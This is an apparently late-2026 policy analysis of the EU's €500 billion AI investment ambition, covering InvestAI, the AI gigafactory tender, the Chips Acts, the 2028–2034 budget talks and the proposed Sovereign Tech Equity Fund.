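The Tony Blair Institute's *Europe in the Age of AI*, by contrast, calls on Europe to match its global peers in AI investment. Its definition of Europe includes the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine as well as the EU, which would spread the cost over a larger economy. Past underinvestment is another argument for spending more. WKO attributes much of Europe's productivity shortfall against the United States to two decades of weaker investment in information and communication technology, and fears that Europe could repeat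 the mistake with AI. But that investment includes ordinary firms buying computers and software, so the history is at least as good an argument for helping manufacturers and hospitals adopt AI as for building gigafactories.

Expected demand is a better yardstick for most of the money. Wu cites a McKinsey projection that European data centres will need 35 gigawatts for their computing equipment by 2030, while the Commission expects the EU to have 28 gigawatts of capacity. The EU's shortfall could be smaller than 7 gigawatts, because McKinsey's figure may cover countries outside the EU, or larger, because it leaves out the power for cooling. Seven gigawatts would cost about €120 billion at Implement's implied price and €280 billion at the French one. An extra €500 billion would cover either, with money left for chips and models.

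Money is only one of the obstacles. The Commission's preferred policy option in its impact assessment includes faster permits for data centres, and the Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness* argues that simpler permitting in special zones would attract private investment without large public spending. If slow permits are holding back projects that investors already want to build, faster permits could close part of the shortfall before Europe raises any of the €500 billion.

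## How much of the money has already been promised?

The EU had announced several large sums for AI and chips before the Dublin meeting, and von der Leyen did not say whether the €500 billion includes them. The largest is InvestAI, an initiative to mobilise €200 billion for AI. If the €500 billion includes InvestAI, about €300 billion of it would be new. But most of InvestAI consists of private pledges. The EU and national governments have set aside less than €3 billion for the next round of AI and chip-design projects.

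### InvestAI

Von der Leyen announced InvestAI at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025. Companies and investors in the EU AI Champions Initiative, a private alliance, had already pledged €150 billion over five years, and she said the EU would add €50 billion. Investors had therefore promised three-quarters of the €200 billion total without InvestAI. They can withdraw that money because their pledges are statements of intent, not contracts.

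Much of the €50 billion was not new either. The Commission said the first money would come from existing programmes, such as the research programme Horizon Europe. Parliament and the Council had agreed those programmes' budgets years earlier. No single law or budget line provides the €50 billion.

Newly announced funding can come from existing budgets. On 17 November 2026, four days after Dublin, the Commission opened Horizon Europe calls worth €297 million, according to its *Commission launches over €290 million to boost EU tech sovereignty and beyond*. They include €107 million for AI projects, such as safer frontier models and robotics. Researchers and companies can apply until 18 March 2027. The money comes from the programme's existing plan for 2026 and 2027, so the calls did not increase EU spending.

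Von der Leyen earmarked €20 billion of InvestAI for a fund to build AI gigafactories. In mid-November 2026, EconoTimes still described this fund as a proposal without formal approval, meant to attract at least an equal amount from private investors. But in November 2025, Digital Watch's *Europe prepares formal call for AI Gigafactory projects* had given €20 billion as the cost of the whole gigafactory plan, with the Commission paying 17%, member states 17% and industry 66%. On that split, public bodies would pay €6.8 billion. Adding the €20 billion fund to the cost of the gigafactories probably counts the same money twice.

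### How the gigafactory programme works

The first plan was for four or five gigafactories. In January 2026 the Council of the EU changed the law to allow them, because the existing rules covered only smaller facilities. It assigned the project to the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers together.

EuroHPC JU opened the bidding on 30 July 2026. By then, the plan had grown to seven sites and about €30 billion. Its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) divides these into four medium and three large sites, each built in two stages. The chip numbers in the table are minimums, expressed as equivalents of Nvidia's H100, an older AI chip.

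| | Each medium site | Each large site | All seven sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, first stage | 25,000 | 40,000 | 220,000 |
| EU money, first stage | €100 million | €200 million | €1 billion |
| Chips at full size | 75,000 | 100,000 | 600,000 |
| Further EU money, second stage | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million | Up to €4 billion |

Member states must at least match the EU's money at each stage, which brings the public total to about €10 billion. EuroHPC JU expects private investors to provide more than €20 billion.

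The process has five steps:

1. A consortium of companies, investors and public bodies submits a bid for both stages.
2. EuroHPC JU ranks the bids and signs contracts with the best ones.
3. The consortium raises the money and builds the first stage within 18 months.
4. When the site has passed a technical audit and opened, the EU and member states start paying for computing time. They pay in instalments over five years.
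5. If the next long-term EU budget provides the money, they sign further contracts, and the consortium has up to 12 months to expand the site to full size.

Public bodies are therefore customers of the gigafactories and do not pay for their construction. The law also allowed them to contribute directly to the cost of the computing equipment, as Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) points out, but EuroHPC JU chose to buy computing time instead. This protects taxpayers, who pay nothing if a site never opens, but the consortium has to finance the whole site before it receives any income. In the first stage, a large site would receive €400 million from the EU and member states together, or €80 million a year for five years. The consortium would still need a loan, though it could show the bank that contract when applying.

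If the seven sites cost €30 billion to build, the consortia have to raise all of it, and public purchases later return up to a third. The usual description of the €30 billion as one-third public and two-thirds private obscures this.

In return, public bodies get AI platforms and services as well as access to chips. At the large sites, 60% of the computing time they buy at first is for platforms on which researchers and developers can train and adapt models. The other 40% is for ready-made AI services, which suit public administrations and small companies without AI specialists. At the medium sites, the split is half and half.

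The EU's share could also be smaller than the table suggests. EuroHPC JU limits it to 17% of what a consortium spends on computing equipment, which excludes buildings and running costs. A large site would have to spend about €5.9 billion on equipment to receive the full €1 billion. EuroHPC JU estimates that a gigafactory needs at least €4–5 billion in total. If a large site cost €5 billion and all of it went on equipment, the EU could pay no more than €850 million.

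Only the €1 billion for the first stage is available in the current EU budget. The other €4 billion depends on the budget for 2028–2034, which the member states have not yet agreed. Without it, the public contracts would cover only the first stage, and Europe could end up with 220,000 chips, little more than a third of the number planned. That would still be a large increase, since JUPITER, the most powerful of the EU's existing AI machines, has the equivalent of about 24,000.

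At full size, the seven sites would need at least 930 megawatts for their computing equipment, less than 2% of the 53 gigawatts Europe would have to add to reach the Commission's goal for data centres. The gigafactories are meant to handle the most demanding AI work, not to supply most of Europe's capacity, but the programme is still far smaller than the scale von der Leyen described in Dublin.

### Who wants to build them, and when?

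Eighteen member states had signed the joint purchasing agreement when the call opened, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026). They include France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Spain, but not the Netherlands or Austria. *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers* (Haeck, 2026) reported that Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain were backing plans for the large sites.

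EuroHPC JU has since moved the deadline twice. Bids were originally due on 12 November, but in October the organisers postponed the deadline to 3 December because nobody had bid, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The absence of bids is weak evidence of a lack of interest, because three weeks remained before the original deadline and companies often submit large bids at the last moment.

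The second delay came on 5 November, when EuroHPC JU moved the deadline for medium sites to 4 February 2027 so that member states could finish their budget procedures and commit their share. Some of the national money that is supposed to match the EU's €1 billion had therefore not yet been committed a week before the original deadline. The deadline for large sites stayed at 3 December.

There appears to be no public list yet of who bid for the large sites. Companies' announcements and press reports show only who planned to take part:

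- **Nordic and Baltic countries:** Nokia, the telecoms company Telia and three other firms plan a joint bid with sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden. They had not yet chosen the Swedish site when Stan (2026), in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, reported the plan on 16 November.
- **Spain and Portugal:** Telefónica leads a €4 billion project at Móra la Nova in Catalonia and would provide 10–15% of the capital, according to Lockwood, a supercomputing engineer who has compiled a list of likely bidders.
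- **France:** The cloud company Scaleway leads a group that eventually wants the equivalent of 288,000 H100 chips. That is almost three times the minimum for a large site, but the EU would not pay any more for it.
- **Germany:** Several groups have shown interest. Rhein-Zeitung's *EU startet Milliardenprojekt für sieben KI-Gigafactories* (2026) named Deutsche Telekom and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the group that owns Lidl, as contenders. Polarise (2026), a cloud company in Düsseldorf, said in August that it intended to bid as part of a consortium.

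Some companies are having doubts. Vodafone and the web host Ionos have left a consortium led by the German builder Hochtief, Seyfferth (2026) reports in *Vodafone und Ionos verlassen Hochtiefs KI-Konsortium*, citing the newspaper Handelsblatt. Deutsche Telekom's chief executive, Tim Höttges, has set conditions for taking part. Bernhard reports in *Ausverkauft* that Höttges thinks the terms of the tender could leave too much of a gigafactory's capacity unused.

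Höttges's objection is worth taking seriously because his company, Deutsche Telekom, already runs a fully booked AI data centre in Munich. It is spending almost €250 million to double the number of chips there, and Bavaria's premier praised the project for not using state money, according to the Bayerische Staatszeitung. So there is demand for AI computing in Germany. But the expanded site will draw 20 megawatts, while a large gigafactory needs 150, and finding customers for a site of that size is much harder.

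The number of interested groups has also fallen since the first, non-binding round in 2025, which drew 76 proposals from 16 countries. By June 2026 only about ten companies were still interested, according to The Next Web's *The EU’s €20 billion plan for five AI gigafactories is falling apart*, which blamed delays and unclear funding. Part of the decline was inevitable, since 76 proposals were competing for four or five places and many had to merge. Ten serious bidders could still fill seven sites, but EuroHPC JU would have little choice among them.

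EuroHPC JU plans to choose the winners in early 2027, and construction should begin the same year, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). The mid-2028 opening target in Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) now looks optimistic, because a consortium that signs in March 2027 and uses its full 18 months would open in September 2028. The medium sites will probably open later because their bidding closes in February. The EU and member states won't pay anything until the sites open. The expansion to full size is unlikely to finish before 2029.

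### AI factories

The smaller AI factories are much further along. EuroHPC JU has chosen 19 of them in 16 countries and puts the investment at €2.6 billion, which probably includes national money. The factories offer users computing time, data and technical help. Another 13 "antennas" offer similar support in places without a factory. In May, Virkkunen said that Europe has about 8,000 AI start-ups and that many of them lack computing capacity, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote by Henna Virkkunen, Executive Vice-President European Commission* (2026).

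Some of the machines are already running. JUPITER, in Germany, is among the world's ten most powerful supercomputers, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). Alice Recoque, a machine of the same class in France, should arrive in 2027. EuroHPC JU said in its July announcement of the gigafactory call that it was still overseeing the setup of the 19 factories, so not all of the €2.6 billion has produced working computers yet.

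### Chips

The first Chips Act, in force since 2023, had a headline figure of €43 billion, of which €3.3 billion was to come from the EU budget. Most of the rest was national subsidies and private investment. Of the €80 billion in projects announced, €52 billion worth are now under way, the largest result of any of these programmes.

The Commission proposed Chips Act 2.0 in June 2026, but Parliament and the Council still have to agree on it. The Commission's €120 billion figure for semiconductors is an estimate of need, so it doesn't count as a promise.

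The most recent money for chips is the €525 million that the Commission committed to the European Chip Design Platform in November 2026. The platform gives small companies access to expensive chip-design software, and €440 million of the total is for grants to start-ups. A single large factory can cost €10 billion, so the money would make little difference to manufacturing. It could matter more in design, where a start-up's main costs are engineers and software.

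### Adding up the promises

The table puts the programmes side by side. The last column marks sums that appear in more than one headline.

| Programme | Headline | Public money behind it | Legal status | Committed or built by December 2026 | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InvestAI | €200 billion | €50 billion, partly from existing programmes | Political initiative | €150 billion in private pledges | Includes the next two rows |
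| InvestAI facility | €20 billion | Unclear | Proposed | Nothing | **Counted in InvestAI and probably in the gigafactories** |
| AI gigafactories | €30 billion | Up to €10 billion, half from the EU | Law in force, bidding under way | €1 billion of EU money set aside, no sites chosen | **Counted in InvestAI** |
| AI factories | €2.6 billion | Most or all of it | In operation or being set up | 19 sites chosen, some machines running | Possibly counted in InvestAI |
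| First Chips Act | €43 billion, later about €80 billion | €3.3 billion from the EU, plus national subsidies | Law in force | Projects worth €52 billion under way | Includes the Chip Design Platform |
| Chip Design Platform | €525 million | €525 million | Funding committed | Grants to start-ups to follow | **Counted in the first Chips Act** |
| Chips Act 2.0 | €120 billion needed | Not settled | Proposed | Nothing | None |
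| Horizon Europe digital calls | €297 million | €297 million | Open for applications | No projects chosen | Possibly counted in InvestAI |

The headline figures add up to about €333 billion, excluding the €120 billion for Chips Act 2.0 and using the higher figure for the first Chips Act. Counting each sum only once reduces the total to roughly €283 billion, which would leave €217 billion of the €500 billion as new money.

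About €300 billion of the €500 billion would be new, after subtracting the €200 billion promised under InvestAI, the only large promise that still lies ahead. Also subtracting the money for the first Chips Act and the AI factories would probably make the figure too low. Von der Leyen was speaking about investment that Europe still needs, and companies have been spending the Chips Act money since 2023, while the AI factories are largely paid for.

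This assumes that the €500 billion includes InvestAI, which von der Leyen didn't say. There is some evidence that it includes at least the gigafactories. She mentioned them shortly before giving the figure, and the Commission's June list of investment needs has a €100 billion line that covers them. If the €500 billion updates that list, it already includes the €30 billion for gigafactories. If it leaves out every earlier programme, the whole sum is new, and Europe would need about €700 billion in total to deliver InvestAI as well.

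The result is very different if only budgeted money counts. The EU has set aside €1 billion for the gigafactories, and member states are supposed to add at least as much. The Chip Design Platform and the Horizon Europe calls bring the total to about €2.8 billion. Including all €52 billion of the chip projects under way would raise it to about €55 billion. Between €445 billion and €497 billion would still have to be found, depending on how much of the chip money companies have already spent.

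Private projects outside the EU's programmes could reduce the gap. The Next Web reports that the Japanese investor SoftBank has a €75 billion deal in France, more than twice the cost of all seven gigafactories. If the Commission counts this deal, and it isn't already among InvestAI's private pledges, the new money needed would fall from €300 billion to €225 billion.

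## How much could the next EU budget provide?

The digital part of the EU's 2028–2034 budget would cover about a tenth of the €500 billion if the Commission got everything it asked for, and probably less than 9% under the latest compromise draft. Neither amount is certain, because EU leaders failed to agree on the budget when they met on 26 and 27 November.

### The Commission's proposal

On 16 July 2025, the Commission proposed a seven-year budget of €1.985 trillion in current prices, or €1.76 trillion in constant 2025 prices. Current prices include expected inflation, which constant prices leave out. In a negotiating draft of December 2025, the Council of the EU used constant 2025 prices throughout and planned to adjust them by about 2% a year. At that rate, €1 billion in 2025 prices becomes €1.2 billion by 2034. News reports use both kinds of figure, so a lower number can reflect a different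 price basis rather than a cut.

The European Competitiveness Fund would receive €234.3 billion, according to the European Parliament's *European Competitiveness Fund*. Under the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), it would merge 14 existing funding instruments. Most of its money would go to four "windows". The amounts below are in current prices.

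| Window | Budget |
|---|---|
| Digital leadership | €51.5 billion |
| Clean transition and industrial decarbonisation | €26.2 billion |
| Health, biotech, agriculture and bioeconomy | €20.4 billion |
| Security, defence industry and space, plus money outside the windows | About €136 billion |

The digital window's €51.5 billion is 10.3% of €500 billion, or €7.4 billion a year over seven years. Von der Leyen didn't say which year's prices her figure uses. If she meant today's, the fairer comparison is with the window's value in 2025 prices, about €46 billion, which lowers the share to 9%.

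Other sources give different figures for the fund. The largest official one, €409 billion, includes €175.3 billion for Horizon Europe, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Competitiveness Fund*, so its closeness to von der Leyen's €500 billion is misleading. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission 2028-2034 budget proposal includes substantial increase for cyber digital programmes* gives €54.8 billion for the digital window, but its total for the fund is also higher, so it probably counts money that Parliament's summary lists elsewhere. The consultancy Zabala put the whole fund at around €200 billion. It may have used 2025 prices, in which the €234.3 billion in current prices is about €208 billion.

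Not all of the digital window would be new money for AI. The window would replace the current Digital Europe programme, which also pays for cybersecurity and digital skills, and that work will still need funding after 2027. The EU's share of the gigafactories' second stage could use about 8% of the window, and the Sovereign Tech Equity Fund would also rely partly on the next budget.

Some digital spending would also come from other parts of the fund. In its *ECF Assessment* (2026), DIGITALEUROPE, a technology trade association, welcomed a report in Parliament that set aside €14.73 billion for digitalising energy infrastructure and €4 billion for digital health systems. Adding both to the digital window gives about €70 billion, or 14% of the €500 billion. Horizon Europe would also pay for AI research. But the investment von der Leyen described in Dublin did not include smart electricity meters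 or hospital records, so the digital window alone is the better measure.

### The drafts get smaller

The member state holding the Council's six-month rotating presidency drafts compromises. Cyprus held it in the first half of 2026. Its June draft would have lowered the total only slightly, to €1.947 trillion, but Agence Europe reported that most of the reduction would fall on competitiveness and on the EU's spending abroad. Ireland took over in July and proposed €1.83 trillion in October. Costa then presented his own compromise on 21 November, eight days after Dublin. He proposed €1.78 trillion, or €1.58 trillion in 2025 prices, according to Público's *Costa propone recortar el presupuesto europeo para 2028-2034 hasta el 10%* (2026).

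None of the published accounts of these drafts gives an amount for the digital window, but they do give the cut to the budget heading that contains it, "competitiveness, prosperity and security". The table is based on the assumption that the window would shrink or grow in proportion to that heading. Parliament's row reflects the position of its Budgets Committee.

| Version | Total, current prices | Change to the heading | Digital window | Share of €500 billion |
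|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, July 2025 | €1.985 trillion | None | €51.5 billion | 10.3% |
| Parliament | 10% above the Commission | About +10% | About €57 billion | 11% |
| Irish presidency, October 2026 | €1.83 trillion | −12.8% | About €45 billion | 9.0% |
| Costa, November 2026 | €1.78 trillion | About −16% | About €43 billion | 8.7% |

The cut to the digital window could be larger or smaller than assumed. The same heading pays for Horizon Europe, the student exchange programme Erasmus+ and cross-border transport and energy links, all of which have strong supporters. If leaders protected those and cut the digital window by 32%, twice the average for the heading, it would fall to €35 billion, or 7% of the €500 billion. If they didn't cut the window at all, it would stay at 10.3% of the €500 billion.

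Costa's draft would cut the competitiveness heading by 16%, more than most of the budget. The Commission proposed €589.6 billion for the heading, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes €410 billion Competitiveness Fund*. That is 30% of the Commission's total, but the cut of about €94 billion would make up nearly half of the €204 billion that Costa wants to save. Spending abroad would be cut by 21%, according to The New Union Post's *Costa's 2028-2034 MFF nego box further cuts Global Europe* (2026).

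Compared with the 2021–2027 budget, Costa's plan would still raise competitiveness spending by 120%, defence by 232% and Horizon Europe by 57%, according to The Brussels Times' *Costa proposes EU funding shifts with spending hikes and revenue reforms* (2026). Under either plan, technology would therefore get much more EU money than it does now. But these increases start from a low base, so they wouldn't bring the EU budget much closer to €500 billion.

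Restoring the digital window to the Commission's figure of €51.5 billion would also cost only about €8 billion, less than 0.5% of Costa's total. Even doubling that figure would add only another €51.5 billion. The window is small mainly because no government has made a larger one a condition for agreeing to the budget.

### Parliament wants more

Parliament must consent to the spending caps and wants them to be higher. Its Budgets Committee voted by 26 to 9, with five abstentions, for a budget of 1.27% of the EU's gross national income, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU long-term budget* reported. That excludes another 0.11% to service the debt from the pandemic recovery programme, which the committee wants to keep outside the caps so that repayments don't reduce other spending. The committee would spread the extra money evenly over the three headings that finance EU policies.

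Parliament's lead negotiators rejected the Irish draft as soon as it appeared. One of them, Siegfried Mureșan, said it "cannot be the starting point for an agreement", according to The Brussels Times' *EU budget battle intensifies as Parliament rejects Irish Presidency draft* (2026). He argued that the Commission's proposal would only keep the budget at its present level, and that inflation had already cut its purchasing power by around 10% while national budgets grew. His colleagues also objected that the draft did not address new sources of revenue. Costa's draft does, but it proposes a smaller budget than the Irish one.

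Parliament could veto the budget but is not very likely to. Members would be rejecting it for spending too little on things they want, and a veto would immediately delay the money for those things. But threatening a veto has worked before. In autumn 2025, members threatened to vote the budget down over a plan to merge farm and regional funds, and the Commission made concessions in November, according to *EU's multiannual financial framework 2028-2034*, an analysis by the Paris think tank IDDRI.

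The law that would create the Competitiveness Fund is being negotiated separately from the budget. Member states agreed on a partial position in June, which left out all budget figures, according to The Brussels Times' *EU advances plan to consolidate funding tools, pushing clean tech, defence*. DIGITALEUROPE expected talks between Parliament, the Council and the Commission to start towards the end of 2026. Negotiators can settle who may apply and under what rules, but they can't settle the amount until the leaders agree on the budget.

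### What governments want

Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden are pushing for a smaller budget. Most of them pay in more than they receive (Zhu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026, *Special EU summit lays bare divisions over long-term budget, Ukraine funding*). Costa's cuts did not go far enough for the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, who also opposes new EU borrowing. The Dutch government wants to keep its country's rebate, a discount on what it pays.

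Merz and the Finnish prime minister, Petteri Orpo, want the EU to prioritise spending on competitiveness and defence, and Orpo said Costa's cuts in those areas went too far. Their position is consistent only if the savings come from farm subsidies and regional funds.

Seventeen governments, including those of Italy, Poland, Romania and Spain, oppose that. They call themselves the Friends of Cohesion, after the EU's name for its regional policy, and want to protect the farm payments and development money they receive. They have a real grievance, since Costa's plan would cut both below current levels in constant prices. Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, refuses any deal under which Italy pays more and receives less. An EU-funded road or training centre is also a more certain benefit to a Polish or Romanian region than a share in an AI industry that may grow up around Paris or Munich.

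The two camps together make up 24 of the 27 governments, and neither puts AI first. Germany and Sweden stressed defence and security, while Spain and Italy wanted more for agriculture and the regions, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders fail to agree on seven-year budget* (2026). Many governments that support money for data centres would therefore give it up for something they want more.

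France comes closest to defending it. President Emmanuel Macron called Costa's cuts a "strategic mistake" that would limit investment in making European industry more competitive. Xinhua reported that, after the Dublin meeting, he had called for more investment in AI and said that he and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, would host a meeting of technology leaders in Paris on 2 December. Jetten also wants technological independence but with a smaller EU budget, which is possible if companies or national governments pay.

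### New revenue

To get around the dispute over national contributions, Costa proposed five new sources of EU revenue: a levy on large companies' digital services, the charge on carbon-intensive imports, electronic waste that countries don't recycle, tobacco, and the EU's market in carbon permits. National contributions would then rise only from 0.80% to 0.82% of gross national income on average. At the present size of the EU economy, that increase is a little under €4 billion a year for all 27 countries together.

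It is unclear how much the new sources would bring in. The Brussels Times reported that they and existing revenue would together provide about €60 billion a year. Two days earlier, *EUCO President Costa wants to cut EU budget by over €200 billion* (2026), from the same outlet, had attributed the €60 billion to the new sources alone. Even if the new sources did raise that much, they would cover less than a quarter of a budget averaging €254 billion a year.

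The digital levy matters most here because it would fall largely on the American companies whose services Europe wants to depend on less. Luxembourg's prime minister, Luc Frieden, warned that the United States would retaliate, and Ireland's Micheál Martin said the levy would undermine the EU's competitiveness. Both countries host the European headquarters of large American technology companies, so they have more to lose than most. But Frieden's warning is reasonable whatever his motives, because if the United States responded by limiting exports of chips or AI models, the levy could harm European AI developers more than its revenue would help them.

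New revenue sources need unanimous approval and national ratification, so the levy could easily fail. Leaders would then have to raise contributions, which the seven governments oppose, or cut spending again.

### Common borrowing

The EU could also borrow jointly. Supporters argue that this spreads the cost of a large investment over the years in which Europe benefits from it, and lets countries with weak finances take part. In a joint letter of March 2020, the leaders of nine countries, including France, Italy, Spain and Belgium, called for a common debt instrument to deal with the pandemic, and the recovery programme followed that summer. However, the letter says little about technology, and Belgium is now among the countries that want a smaller budget. No leader appears to have demanded borrowing for AI at the November summit.

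Merz's refusal is partly about cost. Repaying the pandemic debt will cost about three to four times as much each year as the Commission's digital window. The case for borrowing also depends on what the EU would buy. Paying for a power line or a chip factory building over 30 years makes sense because both will still be in use, but taxpayers would still be paying for AI chips long after operators had replaced them.

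Governments have not ruled out joint debt altogether. On 18 November, the Commission proposed borrowing up to €45 billion on the capital markets for Ukraine in 2027, as EUbusiness' *Brussels proposes €45 billion additional financial support for Ukraine* (2026) reported. Costa said after the summit that 24 countries backed the plan, though Bulgaria would join only the non-military part. Merz accepts the loan if all 27 countries share the cost. He distinguishes emergencies from ordinary spending, and AI investment counts as ordinary spending for now.

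### Ukraine and defence

The Ukraine loan would not take money directly from the digital window. The EU would borrow the money from investors and guarantee the debt with the budget's headroom, the gap between what the EU may demand from its members and what it plans to spend. Ukraine would have to repay the principal only after receiving reparations from Russia. But the headroom also backs the €90 billion loan the EU has already arranged for 2026 and 2027, as well as its other recent lending to Ukraine. Each new guarantee leaves less room for other joint borrowing, including any for technology.

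The loan has also become tied to the budget. The Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia took on no obligations under the earlier loan and want to stay out of this one. Merz said Germany's support for the seven-year budget depends on all 27 countries helping to finance Ukraine. Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, accused Germany of pressuring other members, and the Czech prime minister, Andrej Babiš, wants to keep the issue of Ukraine separate from the talks on regional funds. This dispute is unrelated to technology, but it could delay the Competitiveness Fund.

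Defence competes more directly because it draws on the same fund. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the window for security, the defence industry and space would get €130.7 billion, more than twice as much as the digital window. Some of that money might still pay for secure computing or military AI, but none would go to a start-up that makes software for accountants.

### The November summit

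The leaders' agenda covered the long-term budget, financing for Ukraine and the leadership of the European Central Bank, according to the European Council. Costa held small-group meetings on Thursday, with separate sessions for the seven governments that want a smaller budget and for the Friends of Cohesion. Denmark, Sweden, Belgium and Austria skipped some of the later sessions. Talks ended early on Friday after more than 12 hours, and Costa cancelled the rest of the meeting.

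The leaders agreed on neither the total nor the size of the Competitiveness Fund, so Costa's draft remains a proposal. One diplomat, quoted by Euronews, described the day as "a lot of political theatre" with little detailed negotiation. Leaders rarely give up their main demands at the first attempt, though, and they will meet again on 17 and 18 December. Iain Begg of the London School of Economics describes the difficulty as a trilemma in which governments want a smaller budget, protection for farms and regions, and more money for competitiveness, but can have only two of these. Judging by the drafts since June, they seem to find competitiveness easiest to cut.

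### What happens if there is no deal?

Costa wants an agreement by the end of the year so that Parliament and the Council can pass the necessary laws in 2027 and spending can start in January 2028. Parliament and the Council need that time. Leaders agreed on the previous budget in July 2020, five months before it was due to start, but the law for Horizon Europe did not pass until April 2021.

France votes for a new president on 18 April and 2 May 2027. Macron said that without a deal by the end of December he could not conclude the talks so close to the election, and that his successor would take over in the second half of 2027. The far-right candidate Marine Le Pen has promised to halve France's net contribution. If she wins, other countries would have to pay more or accept a smaller budget, and the first payments could slip well into 2028 or later. Jetten said he had no deadline.

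If the talks dragged on past 2027, the EU could keep spending, because Article 312 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union extends the 2027 spending caps until the Council adopts new ones. But those caps reflect priorities that governments agreed on in 2020, before most of them considered spending much on AI. Farmers and regions would have a claim to most of the money, and the EU could not open the Competitiveness Fund until Parliament and the Council passed a law creating it.

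## What has the Commission proposed so far?

On 25 November 2026, the day before the budget summit, the Commission announced a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund (STEF). It would buy stakes in European companies in AI, quantum computing and other strategic technologies. The Commission envisions a €50 billion fund, a tenth of the sum von der Leyen named in Dublin. The fund doesn't exist yet, and the draft law behind it provides no money.

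### What the Quantum Act provides

Through that draft law, the Quantum Act, the Commission wants to turn Europe's research on quantum technologies into products. Quantum technologies use the behaviour of atoms and particles to compute, send data or take measurements. The act only "lays the groundwork" for STEF, according to the European Commission's *Commission proposes Quantum Act and new Sovereign Tech Equity Fund*. The Commission plans to set up the fund "swiftly" in a separate step with the EIB Group, the member states and others, EUbusiness' *EU proposes sovereign tech equity fund in boost for quantum research* (2026) reported.

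Parliament and the Council must first approve the act. Before the Commission published it, the European Parliament's *Quantum Act* listed Articles 173, 180 and 184 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union as the act's indicative legal basis. Article 173, on industrial competitiveness, lets the Council decide by qualified majority. If the Commission kept that basis, no single government could block the act, but any government could still block the budget that would help pay for the fund.

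The 94-page Quantum Act proposal sets aside no money for research or companies, according to *What the EU Quantum Act changes for quantum companies?* (Stanciuc, 2026). Funding would depend on the next long-term EU budget and the rules of each programme (Xinhua, *EU proposes Quantum Act to boost quantum technology industry*, 2026). Under the act, EuroHPC JU would run competitions on difficult engineering problems, such as building quantum computers that keep working when errors occur. Market-ready projects could gain "strategic project" status, giving them easier access to EU money for expanding production.

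On STEF, the act refers to "equity financing for strategic quantum companies and projects", according to HedgeCo Insights' *European Commission Proposes a €50 Billion Sovereign Tech Equity Fund* (2026), which draws on reporting by Politico. That phrase covers only quantum technology, but Virkkunen told reporters that the fund would extend to every technology the EU considers critical, according to Stanciuc's *EU proposes €50bn Sovereign Tech Equity Fund for AI and quantum* (2026). The Commission also wants the fund to help pay for the June tech sovereignty package, which deals with chips, cloud services and data centres. The fund's scope could still change, because Parliament or the Council may object to using a quantum law to create a general technology fund.

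### Is this the proposal promised in Dublin?

STEF is very probably the first part of what von der Leyen promised, given its timing and her complaint that Europe lacks large investments in technology. But Virkkunen called the €50 billion a "starting point", and the Commission still estimates the total need at about €500 billion, HedgeCo Insights reports.

A fund that buys shares also can't pay for everything von der Leyen listed, so a full plan for the €500 billion would have to include other instruments. Equity suits a company that designs chips or trains AI models. A gigafactory consortium could use some equity too, but it also needs loans and customers, and a university laboratory needs grants.

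HedgeCo Insights describes the €500 billion as the cost of the wider push for technological sovereignty, much as Xinhua did after Dublin. This is some evidence that the figure covers more than AI, although von der Leyen's own words were about AI. The leaders will next discuss AI on 5 February 2027, which would be a natural time for the Commission to clarify what the figure covers and present the details of the fund.

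### Who would pay?

The money would come from EU programmes, the member states, the European Investment Bank and private investors. The Commission hopes to attract six euros of private money for every public euro and wants the fund to start by 2028 (Gupta, 2026, *Why the EU's €50bn bet on AI and quantum*). At that ratio, about €7 billion of the €50 billion would be public money.

The ratio is a hope, and the public share is undecided. Kommersant's *FT* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that officials were still discussing the details of the financing when the news broke. If private investors put in only two euros for every public one, €7 billion of public money would produce a fund of €21 billion. A €50 billion fund would then require almost €17 billion of public money.

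Even €7 billion would be a lot for the EU budget. It is about 14% of the digital window the Commission proposed for 2028–2034, before the cuts now under discussion. Member states and the EIB Group would presumably cover part of the €7 billion.

The six-to-one ratio also leaves unclear how much STEF itself could invest. If private investors pay into the fund, STEF would have €50 billion, enough for 100 stakes of €500 million each. If they instead buy their own shares in the same companies, STEF would have only €7 billion, enough for 14 such stakes, and the €50 billion would be the combined investment by STEF and private investors. An official told the Financial Times that EU money would serve as seed capital to attract private investment, which is consistent with either design.

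Sources also differ on whether the figure is a maximum, a minimum or a target. The Financial Times reported a fund of "up to" €50 billion, according to The News International's *EU plans €50 billion tech fund to reduce US, China dependence* (2026). Virkkunen called the sum a "starting point", which implies a minimum, but also a "target scale". The latter is the most accurate description as long as about €43 billion depends on private investors.

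Gupta expects the fund to be smaller and arrive later than announced, because earlier EU targets that relied on private money fell short. In 2018 the Commission aimed for €20 billion a year of public and private investment in AI. Its own monitoring service estimated the 2019 total at €7.9–9 billion, or 40–45% of the target. If STEF reached the same share of its target, it would raise €20–22.5 billion. The comparison is loose because the 2018 target covered AI investment across the whole economy, while STEF would be a single fund with a manager whose job includes finding investors.

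### The gap above €300 million

The EU already buys stakes in technology companies. Its instruments differ mainly in the size of the "ticket", the amount a fund puts into one company.

| Instrument | Largest ticket | Size | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Innovation Council | €30 million | Part of the EU research budget | Investing |
| Scaleup Europe Fund | €300 million | €5 billion, which the Commission hopes to raise to €25 billion | Investing since autumn 2026 |
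| STEF | Above €300 million | €50 billion envisioned | Planned |

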